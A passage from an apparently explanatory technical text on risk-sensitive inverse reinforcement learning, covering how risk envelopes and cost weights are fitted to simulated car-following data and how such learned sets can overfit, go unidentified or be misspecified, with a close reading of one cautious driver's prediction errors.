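The observer doesn't know the driver's costs either. Singh and colleagues describe them with six features that penalise getting too close to the leader, trailing too far behind, driving at a different speed, accelerating jerkily, drifting sideways from the leader and leaving the road. The feature weights c are non-negative and sum to one. They fit the offsets r and weights c jointly by maximising the average log-likelihood of the recorded segments.

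It does this in small steps. For the offsets, it uses projected gradient steps, which move r in the direction that raises the likelihood and, if the limits have become contradictory, return it to the nearest value for which some distribution satisfies them all. For the weights, it uses entropic mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by a positive factor and then rescales them to sum to one.

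Offsets and weights can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a follower in situation A keeps a gap of 3.6. An envelope with an upper end of 0.4 explains this gap. So does risk neutrality with the nominal probability of 0.3, if the penalty for a wrong gap is about 1.56 times as large when the leader brakes as when it does not. Both explanations fit situation A equally well, so they are not identified from A alone. In B, the risk-neutral follower would still keep a gap of 3.6, while the follower with the envelope [0.2, 0.4] would keep 2.8.

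The weights Singh and colleagues report show that this can matter in practice. For one driver, the weight on trailing too far behind was 0.64 with a fitted envelope and 0.23 under risk neutrality. For another, it was 0.52 and 0.56. An observer should therefore interpret a fitted envelope together with the weights that came with it.

### Which limits the data can move

Fitting the offsets requires knowing how the risk of each sequence changes with them. The linear program that computes the risk also gives this information. Each limit has a dual variable λ, the rate at which the highest expected cost would rise if the observer loosened that limit. Raising an offset tightens its limit, so for a single linear program the gradient of the risk with respect to r is −λ.

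In the table above, loosening the upper limit on decelerating would shift probability from changing lanes, which has a cost of 8, to decelerating, which has a cost of 20. The limit's dual variable is therefore 12, so tightening it from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers the risk by 0.12. The lower limits on doing nothing and accelerating have dual variables of 4 and 2. The other five limits have dual variables of zero because the least favourable distribution does not reach them. With four outcomes, at most three of the eight limits can determine the solution to any one of these programs, apart from ties.

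The likelihood depends on how the sequences compare with one another, so a limit must also affect some of them more than others. If the driver planned only one manoeuvre ahead, a demonstration's contribution to the slope of the log-likelihood in r(j) would be

β × (λ_j at the chosen sequence − average λ_j over the menu),

where the average uses the model's choice probabilities. In situation A, the dual variable of the upper limit is 52 − 8u, so the slope is 8β times the difference between the model's average gap and the gap the follower kept. If the follower keeps a smaller gap than the model expects, the upper limit moves inward. If λ_j were the same for every gap, the demonstration would not move the limit at all. With two manoeuvres, the slope also includes dual variables from the second stage, so a limit that has no effect on the first stage can still move.

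A limit that is never active in these programs, such as the lower end of the interval in situation A, has a slope of zero. A likelihood fit therefore leaves it at its starting value unless another part of the algorithm moves it. The resulting value may look like a finding about the driver although no action supports it. Elimination would leave the limit at the edge of the simplex, where it is clear that nothing is known about it. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey of methods that train predictions for use in optimisation problems, describes a related difficulty in which slight changes to a constraint may leave the best solution unchanged, so the gradient is zero and training cannot proceed from it.

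### Redundant limits and the 0.01 adjustment

Because the four probabilities sum to one, the limits on one outcome affect how probable the others can be. *CreINNs* (2024), which uses similar limits in neural network classifiers, gives the rule that an outcome's highest possible probability is the smaller of its own upper limit and one minus the sum of the other outcomes' lower limits. Suppose the fit raises the lower limit on decelerating in the table from 0.20 to 0.45. Accelerating can then have a probability of at most 1 − 0.20 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.30. Its upper limit of 0.40 is now redundant, because any value from 0.30 to 1 would describe the same set.

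Redundant limits can cause a numerical problem. If more limits meet at a corner than are needed to define it, the dual variables are not unique, and neither is the gradient. Singh and colleagues avoid this with a heuristic. Whenever the fit finds a redundant limit during the projection step, it adds 0.01 to that limit's offset, provided that the set does not become empty. (If the costs make every point on a face equally bad, which causes a similar ambiguity, they slightly distort the costs.)

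Adding to an offset always moves the face inward. In the example, the upper limit on accelerating would move from 0.40 to 0.29 over 11 updates, where it is no longer redundant and cuts slightly into the set. If the fit later lowers the limit on decelerating to 0.20 again, the upper limit on accelerating stays at 0.29 unless fitting the data moves it back out. The final set could then be narrower than the demonstrations require because of the path the optimiser took.

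This adjustment is the only part of the published method that favours smaller sets. Singh and colleagues maximise the likelihood with no penalty on r, and the only constraint on the offsets is that the set must not be empty. The adjustment does not replace a penalty (see the section on regularisation), because it does not pull the estimate towards any particular distribution and its strength does not depend on the amount of data.

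### What the method gives up

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they lose two guarantees by abandoning elimination. First, the fitted set may not contain the true envelope, because of how the likelihood handles noise. In the car-following example, the fitted upper end is an average, so it falls below the true value about half the time. Second, their proof that predictions become exact with enough suitable demonstrations no longer applies. In return, their method can handle plans over several manoeuvres and tolerate imperfect actions.

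Fitting by maximum likelihood also loses the convexity that made each step of elimination easy to solve. The log-likelihood can have several peaks, so two runs from different starting values may end with different envelopes, and neither is certain to be the best fit. The log-likelihood also has kinks at values of r and c where the least favourable distribution jumps from one corner to another. Non-convexity is therefore still a problem, but a poor solution now gives a worse fit, whereas in elimination it would have given a false guarantee.

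### Thirteen numbers from a minute of driving

For each driver, the fit has eight free offsets and five free weights, since the six weights sum to one. A minute of training data contains 40 segments of 1.5 seconds, or about three for each of these 13 parameters.

Even this ratio is too favourable. Each segment enters the likelihood only as one choice from a menu of 15. The segments don't provide equal information about all the offsets, because a limit can move only if it is active in some of the plans. If decelerating is the costliest manoeuvre whenever the cars are close, those segments provide a lot of information about the upper limit on decelerating and little about the lower one. The count also leaves out numbers the researchers set by hand, including the size of the menu and a scale for each cost feature.

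Singh and colleagues use the same minute of data to build the menu, fit the weights and fit the envelope. Some newer methods that learn sets from data divide the data between jobs. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes one for uncertain quantities such as energy data, in which half of each training batch determines the set's size and the other half determines how its shape should change. Splitting 40 segments this way would leave 20 for each job. Recording the driver for longer would be better, but that is not always possible, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A factory robot, for example, may have to learn a new worker's attitude to risk during one short task.

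The comparison model, risk-neutral IRL (RN-IRL), uses the same kind of likelihood but replaces the highest expected cost over P_r with the expected cost under the simulator's true probabilities, so its only free parameters are the five weights. Risk-sensitive IRL (RS-IRL), which also fits the envelope, can reproduce RN-IRL exactly by setting all eight limits so that the envelope contains only those probabilities. The best RS-IRL fit therefore matches the training minute at least as well as the best RN-IRL fit, even for a perfectly risk-neutral driver. Testing whether the eight offsets improve the predictions requires driving data that was not used to fit either model.

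## What overfitting means for a learned set

Held-out data are demonstrations that the observer did not use to fit the model. Overfitting is one of several possible causes of a large prediction error on them.

### A definition based on prediction error

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, compare two models that both reproduce every choice in a data set, and say that one overfits if it predicts new choices worse than the other. They measure prediction error as the probability that the model and the person would choose differently in a new situation from the same source. Real drivers' actions are noisy, so few models reproduce all of them, and driving data needs a slightly looser definition. A learned set overfits if it matches the training demonstrations better than a more constrained fit does but predicts new ones worse.

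In the car-following example, the follower's true envelope is [0.2, 0.4], so it intends a gap of 3.6 in situation A and 2.8 in situation B. The observer has one demonstration of each. The follower keeps exactly 3.6 in A, but it keeps 3.2 in B, an ordinary slip if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 as before. Since q = (u − 2)/4, the observer infers the set [0.3, 0.4]. This set matches both demonstrations perfectly, but the model then predicts 3.2 instead of 2.8 every time B recurs.

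Suppose a second observer allows only intervals centred on the nominal probability of 0.3, and so fits one number instead of two. The least-squares fit to the same demonstrations is [0.25, 0.35], which gives gaps of 3.4 in A and 3.0 in B. Each gap differs by 0.2 from the demonstrated gap and by 0.2 from the intended one, whereas the first observer's set gives the intended gap in A but is wrong by 0.4 in B. If A and B are equally common, the mean squared error relative to the intended gaps is 0.04 for the constrained fit and 0.08 for the free one, so the free fit overfits. More generally, when both training gaps contain random errors of the same size, the free fit's squared error is on average about twice that of the constrained fit.

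The constraint helps because this follower's envelope is centred on 0.3. For the CVaR follower, whose envelope is [0.07, 0.4], a centred interval would miss both intended gaps by about 0.27, however many demonstrations the observer had.

The free fit turns a random error in the data into a systematic error in prediction. The follower's slips in B average out over many encounters, but the model's error doesn't, because a slip in the data now determines the lower end of the set. Even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 0.16 in B because of the slips, and the misplaced lower end adds another 0.16.

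The error also carries over to situations the observer has never seen. The lower end determines the gap whenever the follower has most to lose from the leader not braking. For example, if the penalty for missing the exit were 30 instead of 20, the model would still predict a gap of 3.2. In general, each corner of an envelope determines the action in a class of situations, so one misleading demonstration can distort the predictions for all of them.

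How much this matters depends on how often B comes up. The misplaced lower end adds only 0.016 to the mean squared error if B makes up 10% of future driving, but 0.144 if B makes up 90%. Testing the set only on A would not reveal the problem.

### Too tight, too wide or displaced

A learned set is too tight if it leaves out distributions in the true envelope, too wide if it includes distributions outside it, and displaced if it does both. In the example, small changes in the two training gaps produce all three cases.

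| Training gap in A | Training gap in B | Learned set | Shape | Prediction in A (intended: 3.6) | Prediction in B (intended: 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.2 | [0.3, 0.4] | Too tight | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.6 | 2.4 | [0.1, 0.4] | Too wide | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4.0 | 3.2 | [0.3, 0.5] | Displaced | 4.0 | 3.2 |

A set that is too tight makes the follower look closer to risk-neutral, so the predicted gaps in A and B are too similar. If the set is too wide, it exaggerates the follower's caution and the predicted gaps differ too much. The displaced set in the table has the right width, but both its predictions are too large, as if the follower thought braking was more likely.

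With more than two outcomes, a set can be too wide in one direction and too tight in another. A fit to four manoeuvres might allow too large a range of probabilities for decelerating and too small a range for accelerating. Estimating the set by elimination tends to make it too tight when actions are noisy, while a likelihood fit can make it too tight or too wide.

### Non-identification

From situation A alone, elimination returns [0, 0.4], while a likelihood fit that starts with a lower end of 0.25 may return [0.25, 0.4]. Both sets fit the data equally well, but they predict gaps of 2 and 3 in situation B. This is non-identification rather than overfitting, because the difference did not come from chance features of the data.

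The observer can test for it by refitting from several starting values, or by searching for other sets that fit equally well, and comparing the predictions of the resulting sets. If the predictions for a situation differ widely, the data do not identify the part of the set that matters there. A demonstration in B would help, unlike more demonstrations in A.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that how serious the problem is depends on the purpose. Understanding a person requires knowing their true preferences, but imitating them does not. A driving model can therefore predict well in familiar situations and still be wrong about the driver's attitude to risk.

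A change in the envelope can also offset a change in the cost weights, because only the products of weights and probabilities enter the optimality conditions. If the observer multiplies the penalty for a wrong gap by 4/3 when the leader brakes and by 2/3 when it does not, an envelope of [1/9, 1/4] produces exactly the same gaps as before, 3.6 in A and 2.8 in B. The original envelope, [0.2, 0.4], contains the nominal probability of 0.3, but the new one lies entirely below it, so the same follower now seems to underestimate the chance of braking.

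Demonstrations in A and B cannot distinguish these two explanations, however many there are, but demonstrations in a different situation can. Suppose the added cost in B is 9 instead of 20. Neither outcome is now clearly worse, and the follower picks the gap at which the two outcomes cost the same. This gap depends on the sizes of the penalties as well as how steeply they rise. Under the first explanation, the gap would be 2.88, and under the second, it would be 3.25.

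An observer may be able to recover the weights and the envelope separately if the demonstrations are varied enough. Singh and colleagues tried this in a simulation with three outcomes, three cost features and 200 error-free demonstrations. Their method produces one estimate of the weights for each corner of the set of products, and these estimates clustered tightly around the true weights. They suggest checking for this clustering when the true weights are unknown, since widely scattered estimates are a sign that the method has not separated the weights from the envelope.

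There is little general theory about when such a separation is possible. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, consider the question largely unresolved for coherent risk measures. They let the observer design the situations and assume that the person's true cost function and risk measure are on a finite list of candidates. For a common subclass of coherent measures, they prove under technical conditions that for any two different candidates, some situation distinguishes them. An observer who has only recorded driving cannot design the situations.

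### Misspecification

A model is misspecified if no set it allows can describe the demonstrator. For example, a follower might resemble the minority in Ellsberg's experiment and judge each gap by its most favourable probability. With the range [0.2, 0.4], this follower intends a gap of 2.8 in A and 3.6 in B, the reverse of the cautious follower's gaps. To match these gaps, an observer who assumes caution would need a range with an upper end of 0.2 and a lower end of 0.4, which is impossible. The best compromise is the single value 0.3, which predicts 3.2 in both situations and is wrong by 0.4 in each.

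With slips of the usual size, the mean squared error for this follower is 0.32 in each situation. The overfitted set [0.3, 0.4] has the same held-out error in B, so the observer has to compare held-out error with training error to tell the two faults apart. The overfitted set has zero training error, whereas the misspecified model's error on a large training sample is as high as its error on new data.

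The observer can also check whether the error falls with more training data. If the observer averages the actions in each situation, the overfitted model's error in B falls from 0.32 towards 0.16, while the misspecified model's error stays at 0.32. By this test, hard cuts on noisy actions are misspecification, because more data make the set worse.

Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove misspecification completely, because the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is too complex. In their view, the important question is whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They cite earlier research in which wrong assumptions about a person's available options sometimes caused the inference to fail catastrophically. The driving study may have this problem, since its menu contained 15 control sequences and drivers had many more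 options.

Cheng and colleagues suggest measuring the problem, for a given uncertain cost, by the smallest difference between the person's true risk figure and the figure from any candidate model. They expect that a well-chosen list of candidates can keep this difference small even if the true model is missing from the list. But an observer who sees only actions does not know the true risk figure, so the measure is mainly useful in simulations.

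### Too few cuts

A set can also be too wide because the observer has not yet narrowed it. For example, elimination returns the set [0, 0.4] after one demonstration in A. Overfitting could produce the same set if the follower's only demonstration in B were a gap of 2.0, two standard deviations below the intended 2.8. The predictions would be identical in both cases, so testing on held-out data cannot show whether the set came from overfitting.

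The observer can distinguish overfitting from having too few cuts by removing demonstrations one at a time and refitting. If overfitting produced the lower end, then once the demonstration in B is removed, no action supports that end, and it remains at zero only because zero is the edge of the simplex. If the observer had too few cuts, no demonstration supported the lower end even before the removal. With more than two outcomes, a face of the set can also come from a loose cut, and another demonstration may then narrow the set without contradicting anything in it.

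Having too few cuts overlaps with non-identification, since several sets fit the data in both cases. More recordings of the same kind will narrow the set if the observer has seen too few of a varied range of situations, but not if the missing end never affects the person's actions in those situations.

### The demonstrator's ambiguity and the observer's uncertainty

The follower's envelope is the range of probabilities that the follower guards against. It would still be [0.2, 0.4] if the observer had a million demonstrations. More data would shrink only the observer's uncertainty about where the two ends lie.

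Elimination can mix up these two kinds of uncertainty. After a demonstration in A, the observer knows only that the lower end of the follower's envelope is between 0 and 0.4, so the follower's gap in B could be anything from 2 to 3.6. But an observer who uses [0, 0.4] as the envelope mistakes their own uncertainty for caution by the follower. The model then has the follower guarding against a braking probability of zero, and predicts a gap of exactly 2.

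The demonstrator's ambiguity can also change as the demonstrator learns. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a paper on artificial agents that are sensitive to ambiguity, describes how such an agent's observations update the distributions in its ambiguity set. It finds that with unlimited data these distributions become equal and the ambiguity disappears. The same may happen to people. Singh and colleagues did not tell their participants how likely each manoeuvre was, but they note that participants could have formed an idea of the probabilities while practising. A driver's envelope might therefore narrow during an experiment because the driver is learning, regardless of what the observer knows.

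### Feasible reward sets

Much recent IRL theory studies sets that describe the observer's uncertainty. A feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal. Its members are competing explanations, only one of which needs to be true, and the demonstrator does not guard against any of them. By contrast, all the distributions in an envelope belong to a single explanation.

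Additional demonstrators can shrink a feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of racing drivers with different levels of skill. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an expert chooses action 1 where the choice has no later consequences. The observer learns only that action 1 has at least as high a reward as action 2. If a second driver chooses action 2, and the observer knows that this driver performs at most 0.1 below the expert, then the two rewards differ by at most 0.1. If the second driver had also chosen action 1, the observer would have learned nothing new.

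Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assign each demonstrator a maximum level of suboptimality, find all the rewards compatible with that level, and take the intersection of these sets. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged. The true reward is guaranteed to remain in it only if the assigned levels are high enough. If the observer overestimates a demonstrator's skill, the set can become too small and exclude the true reward, as can also happen when elimination treats noisy actions as exact.

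Even with unlimited data, more than one reward usually remains feasible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that perfect knowledge of a person's optimal behaviour does not fully determine the rewards. More data can therefore reduce the observer's uncertainty only to a limit set by this non-identification.

### Bounding the true set from inside and outside

Reporting two sets instead of one can guard against a misleading estimate. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, call an algorithm inclusion monotonic if, with a chosen high probability, it returns an inner set that lies within the true feasible reward set and an outer set that contains the true set. The two sets divide reward functions into those that are almost certainly compatible with the behaviour, those that almost certainly are not, and those that cannot be classified from the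 data. The paper uses this division to check rewards against highway driving data.

An algorithm could satisfy this definition by always returning an empty inner set and an outer set that contains everything. Lazzati and colleagues therefore also require both sets to approach the best bounds that the data can support. Meeting both requirements takes more data, and their upper bound on the number of recordings needed gains a term that grows with the sixth power of the task's length. If the recordings never cover some parts of the environment, the gap between the two sets may not close even with unlimited data.

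Their theorems are about rewards, but the same idea applies to the envelope in the car-following example. Suppose the observer knows the size of the slips and has ten demonstrations in each situation, whose averages happen to be 3.6 and 2.8. Each end then needs a margin of about 0.07 for both bounds to hold with 95% confidence.

- The inner set is [0.27, 0.33].
- The outer set is [0.13, 0.47].

The follower's gap should then be between 3.3 and 3.9 in A and between 2.5 and 3.1 in B. With only two demonstrations in each situation, the inner set would be empty. As data accumulate, both sets approach [0.2, 0.4], and the difference between them, which represents the observer's uncertainty, vanishes. The width of the remaining interval represents the follower's ambiguity.

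By comparison, elimination with error-free actions provides only the outer set, and a likelihood fit provides neither.

### Capacity and the VC dimension

A model's capacity is the variety of data patterns it can match. A model with greater capacity can more easily match patterns that arose by chance. One measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which statisticians developed for classification. *Recovering utility* (2023) explains that learning preferences is also a form of classification, since each choice between two options puts that pair into one of two classes.

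Basu and Echenique explain the VC dimension with a story about a theorist and a sceptical journal editor. The theorist designs a questionnaire in which each question offers two options, then tries to explain a subject's answers. If the theory could have explained every possible pattern of answers, the editor has no reason to be impressed. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions a questionnaire can have with the theory still able to explain every pattern of answers.

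They calculate it for several theories of choice, including max–min expected utility. A person who follows this theory judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over a set of distributions. With costs in place of payoffs, this is the same model as a risk envelope with a known cost function. Their results depend on the number of possible outcomes:

- Expected utility with a single unknown distribution has a VC dimension equal to the number of outcomes, so it is 4 for the four manoeuvres in the driving study.
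- Max–min expected utility has a VC dimension of 2 if there are two outcomes.
- With three or more outcomes, the VC dimension of max–min expected utility is infinite.

The shape of the simplex explains why three outcomes make such a difference. It is a triangle, and any number of points can be marked on a circle inside it. For each point, a straight line can cut off a small piece of the triangle that contains that point and no other marked point. Each line defines a gamble whose expected cost is positive for distributions in the small piece and negative for those on the other side. A cautious person refuses the gamble if the envelope reaches into the small piece and accepts it otherwise.

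If the person refuses some of these gambles and accepts the rest, the polygon whose corners are the marked points for the refused gambles is an envelope that predicts exactly those answers. If the person accepts them all, the centre of the circle is such an envelope. This works for any number of points. With 40 gambles there are about a trillion patterns of answers, and some envelope fits each of them, even if the person answered by tossing a coin. By contrast, with two outcomes the simplex is a line segment, and an interval has only two ends to adjust.

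### What the result implies for risk envelopes

A theory is learnable if a fixed number of observations is enough to make the model's predictions probably close to the person's choices, for every person the theory allows and every source of situations. Basu and Echenique use the theorem that a theory is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Max–min expected utility with three or more outcomes has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2018) interprets this as susceptibility to overfitting.

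This kind of overfitting can occur without noise, since the theorem assumes that the person's choices follow the theory exactly. It arises from chance in which situations the observer sees. An unrestricted envelope can agree with every observed choice and still be wrong about many others.

Basu and Echenique point out, however, that the VC dimension is finite if the envelope has a limited number of corners. Fixing the normals of its faces, as Singh and colleagues did, imposes such a limit. With a lower and an upper bound on each of four probabilities, the envelope has at most 8 faces and therefore at most 12 corners. The observer can move the faces but cannot turn them to separate arbitrary points on a circle.

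A finite VC dimension can still be large, and counting parameters does not reliably reveal its size. Basu and Echenique note that some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension. A standard example is a sine wave with an adjustable frequency, which can separate suitably placed points in any pattern. Basu and Echenique's calculations also assume known payoffs, and they say that learning the utility function as well would increase the VC dimension. Singh and colleagues fitted the cost weights together with the envelope, so the VC dimension of the envelope alone would understate their model's capacity.

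The infinite VC dimension is consistent with the proof by Singh and colleagues that elimination eventually predicts every action correctly. They assume known and strictly convex costs, and demonstrations that come arbitrarily close to every situation of interest. They also give no single number of demonstrations that is enough for every person and every source of situations. Their observer learns more from each demonstration because it sees an exact choice from a continuous range of gaps rather than a yes or no.

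The VC result is about the worst case. It proves that for some questionnaires an unrestricted envelope can fit any set of answers, but it does not show that ordinary traffic resembles one of those questionnaires. If most of a driver's decisions depend on the same two or three corners of the envelope, the observer may predict them well from little data. Basu and Echenique say that knowing how the situations arise, or controlling them, could avoid their negative conclusion. The result also does not estimate how large the errors will be after 40 segments of driving, so experiments are needed to measure them.

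## Systematic prediction errors in the driving experiments

Singh and colleagues tested both models on ten people in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They asked each driver to follow an erratic leader as closely as possible, both along the road and sideways, without hitting it. The drivers knew the leader's four manoeuvres, and knew that a new one began every 1.5 seconds regardless of what they did. After about a minute of practice, each driver drove for a minute to provide training data, then drove again for the test, which had 51 segments of 1.5 seconds each. The leader performed the same manoeuvres in the same order for all ten drivers.

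RS-IRL, which fits a risk envelope, predicted most drivers' behavior better than RN-IRL, which assumes risk neutrality. But RS-IRL made a few conspicuous errors for one very cautious driver, and Singh and colleagues attributed some of them to overfitting.

### How the study measured errors

For each test segment, a model assigns a probability to each of the 15 control sequences available to the driver. Singh and colleagues compared the distance to the leader under each sequence with the actual distance at every tenth of a second, then took the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The error for the segment is the average of these square roots over the 15 sequences, weighted by their probabilities.

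This measure penalises a model for spreading out its predictions, even if they are centred on the right value. Suppose a driver ends up 22 metres behind the leader. A model that gives equal probability to 20 and 24 metres has an error of 2, while a model that puts all its probability on 21 metres has an error of 1.

Each prediction also starts from the cars' actual positions, so a model has to predict how the distance will change over the next 1.5 seconds but does not have to explain why the driver keeps that distance.

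### Results for the ten drivers

The table gives the average percentage by which RS-IRL reduced the error of RN-IRL over the test segments. Negative numbers mean that RN-IRL was better.

| Driver | Distance to leader | Relative forward speed | Sideways position | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
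| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |

RS-IRL predicted the distance better for all ten drivers, by 10.6% on average, though by less than 4% for drivers 3, 4 and 7. It predicted worse in only three of the forty comparisons, each time by 3% or less. The extra offsets were bound to improve the fit to the training data but could have made predictions on the test data worse. They made them better instead, which suggests the envelopes captured something real about the drivers. However, every driver faced the same test leader, so these are not ten independent tests.

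Singh and colleagues report that the largest gains came from drivers 2, 5, 6 and 9, who were more averse to risk or ambiguity. Driver 4, whom they describe as risk-neutral, followed at about three car-lengths, and the fitted envelope showed no noticeable width or bias. This shows that fitting eight free offsets does not always make a risk-neutral driver appear cautious.

The sideways results are harder to explain. Singh and colleagues consider the two models comparable there because the errors were small (0.19 to 0.42 metres) and the main danger came from the leader's changes of speed. But the average improvement in sideways position was 11.0%, slightly more than for distance, and it was 12.0% even for driver 4, who was risk-neutral.

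Caution about lane changes could explain some of this. Another possible explanation is that RS-IRL made less spread-out predictions, which score better on the error measure. Neither model adjusts β, which sets how randomly a driver chooses, and the cost weights must sum to one, so RN-IRL cannot make choices less random by scaling up its costs. RS-IRL can partly compensate by giving more probability to the manoeuvre for which the control sequences differ most in cost. The published results do not separate this effect from a better description of the driver's attitude to risk.

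### The driver who stayed six car-lengths behind

Driver 2 followed at an average distance of about six car-lengths, or 25 metres, and often slowed down in advance. RS-IRL improved most on RN-IRL for this driver. The leader's true probabilities of accelerating and decelerating were both 0.3, so a risk-neutral driver who knew them would expect the two to balance out. Under every distribution in the fitted envelope, the leader was much more likely to decelerate than to accelerate, with the probability of deceleration between about 0.5 and 0.85 and that of acceleration in a narrow range of very low values.

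RS-IRL did clearly worse than RN-IRL in four of the 51 segments:

- In one segment, driver 2 accelerated to close the distance, and RS-IRL predicted weaker acceleration.
- In two segments, RS-IRL predicted that the driver would brake about one stage, or 1.5 seconds, before the driver did.
- At the end of the test, with the cars six car-lengths apart, the driver braked harder than RS-IRL predicted.

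Singh and colleagues explain all four errors by the shape of the envelope. A driver who expects the leader to slow down also expects the gap to shrink anyway, and so has less reason to accelerate and more reason to brake early. For the last error, they add that the cost function penalises large distances. The cars were already far apart, so under the model there was little reason to brake hard.

This account is plausible, but it attributes opposite errors, braking predicted too early and braking predicted too weakly, to the same exaggerated probability of deceleration, even though both occurred at five to six car-lengths. The cars' speeds may have differed enough to explain this. One could test this account by lowering only the limits on deceleration and seeing whether all four predictions improve. Singh and colleagues do not report such a test.

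This envelope is displaced towards deceleration, with a wide range of probabilities for deceleration and a narrow range for acceleration, so calling it "too tight" would be misleading. These descriptions compare it with the leader's true probabilities, because nobody knows driver 2's true envelope. If the paper's explanation is right, the fitted set probably allows too much probability for deceleration and too little for acceleration.

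Singh and colleagues expect that more training data would narrow the range of probabilities for deceleration. This could help if the leader's braking is the worst outcome, because the least favourable distribution then uses the upper end of the range, 0.85. At six car-lengths, however, the worst outcome may be that the leader accelerates away, because the driver then falls even further behind. The least favourable distribution would then give deceleration a probability near the lower end, which is still 0.5, so lowering only the upper end would not correct the prediction.

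### Was it overfitting?

The paper attributes the prediction errors to "slight overfitting" of the offsets. It does not report a refit with more data, a fit with a penalty on the offsets, refits to different samples of the training segments, or how well the two models fitted the training data.

RN-IRL, the only more constrained model in the study, predicted driver 2 worse on average than the envelope did, so by that comparison the envelope as a whole did not overfit. The envelope predicted four segments worse than RN-IRL, but this is not enough to show overfitting, since even a perfect model of a driver with noisy actions would do worse on some segments by chance. The envelope may still have overfitted compared with a model of intermediate flexibility, such as a CVaR envelope with one adjustable parameter, but the study did not include one.

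The leader's sequence of manoeuvres alone can't explain driver 2's envelope. One would expect 12 decelerations in 40 manoeuvres, give or take about 3, and a training minute with too many might make ordinary reactions look like caution in the fit. But driver 5 followed exactly the same leader, and the fit gave that driver nearly the opposite envelope, with a very low probability of deceleration and a wide range for acceleration. The cause could still be chance variation in driver 2's own actions or a real difference between the two people.

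A more direct test would use the recordings to fit driver 2's envelope to the test drive and predict the training drive. If the new envelope again gave deceleration a probability of 0.5 to 0.85, a chance feature of one drive would be an unlikely explanation. If the range shifted substantially, that would support the authors' diagnosis, although the driver might also have changed between the two drives.

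Chen and colleagues interpret the early braking predictions differently. They describe the envelope as "under-refined", meaning that too many demonstrations were redundant for the set to narrow it properly. This could explain the upper limit of 0.85, because the segments in which the cars are close are the most informative about that limit, and driver 2 seldom came close. It explains the lower limit of 0.5 less convincingly, because a lack of information would not cause the fit to raise that limit from zero. The fit might have started from a higher value, but Singh and colleagues do not report its starting values.

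The fitting procedure moves redundant limits inward by 0.01, but this is also unlikely to explain the low range for acceleration. Deceleration could have a probability of 0.85, so the lower limits on the other three manoeuvres add up to at most 0.15. With deceleration at 0.5, the other limits would therefore allow acceleration to reach at least 0.35. The adjustment would stop lowering acceleration's upper limit at about that value, unless the other limits had been tighter earlier in the fit.

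### Missing costs

An envelope can look too pessimistic because the cost function leaves out something the driver cares about. The cost function in this study penalises being too close to the leader, but the penalty starts only at 2.5 metres, when the cars are about to touch, and then rises gradually. With the weights that Singh and colleagues published for driver 2, the cost per time step is about 0.17 for being level with the leader and about 0.37 for trailing by 25 metres, this driver's usual distance. Leaving aside speed and acceleration, the usual distance therefore has about twice the cost of running into the leader.

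At that distance, the penalty for closeness probably had no effect on the plans. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared for the last 2.3 seconds of the three-second plan, the gap shrinks only from 25 metres to 9, even if driver 2 does nothing. A driver who leaves 25 metres may be thinking more than three seconds ahead, or may just feel comfortable at that distance. The model has no feature for either motive, so the fit may represent either one as an exaggerated fear of braking.

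*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training artificial drivers in a later version of the game with the same six cost features. Its cost function adds a penalty of 5 for every time step in which the cars overlap, to address a related gap: the original features did not explicitly include collisions.

Singh and colleagues argue that the cost function alone cannot explain the drivers' behaviour. For driver 2, RS-IRL and RN-IRL found similar weights, such as 0.24 and 0.23 for jerky acceleration, yet RS-IRL predicted much better. This is good evidence that reweighting the same six features under risk neutrality was not enough to explain the driver's behaviour, but it does not rule out a missing feature, and they chose the features by hand.

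Qu, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* that a simple reward model is less likely to contain the right reward function, while a complex one may overfit. With 40 training segments, an observer who added several features to correct driver 2's envelope could easily end up overfitting instead.

### Reactions that look like anticipation

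The menu of control sequences could also make the model predict braking too early. Because the modelled driver commits to a whole sequence in advance, fitting can attribute braking in reaction to the leader to worry that the leader will decelerate. When the leader does not brake, the model then predicts braking that never comes or comes only in the next segment.

RN-IRL has the same menu but no offsets that could adjust to fit the mistake. This could explain why it did better in the two segments where RS-IRL predicted braking too early. More driving data of the same kind would not help, because drivers would keep reacting and the model would still account for their reactions incorrectly. The observer would need a model in which the driver can respond within a segment.

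The menu is a less likely cause of the weak acceleration that RS-IRL predicted in another segment. Each sequence on the menu is an average of similar ones, so the menu may leave out the driver's strongest accelerations. But both models were limited to the same 15 sequences, and RN-IRL still did better.

### A real bias in the driver

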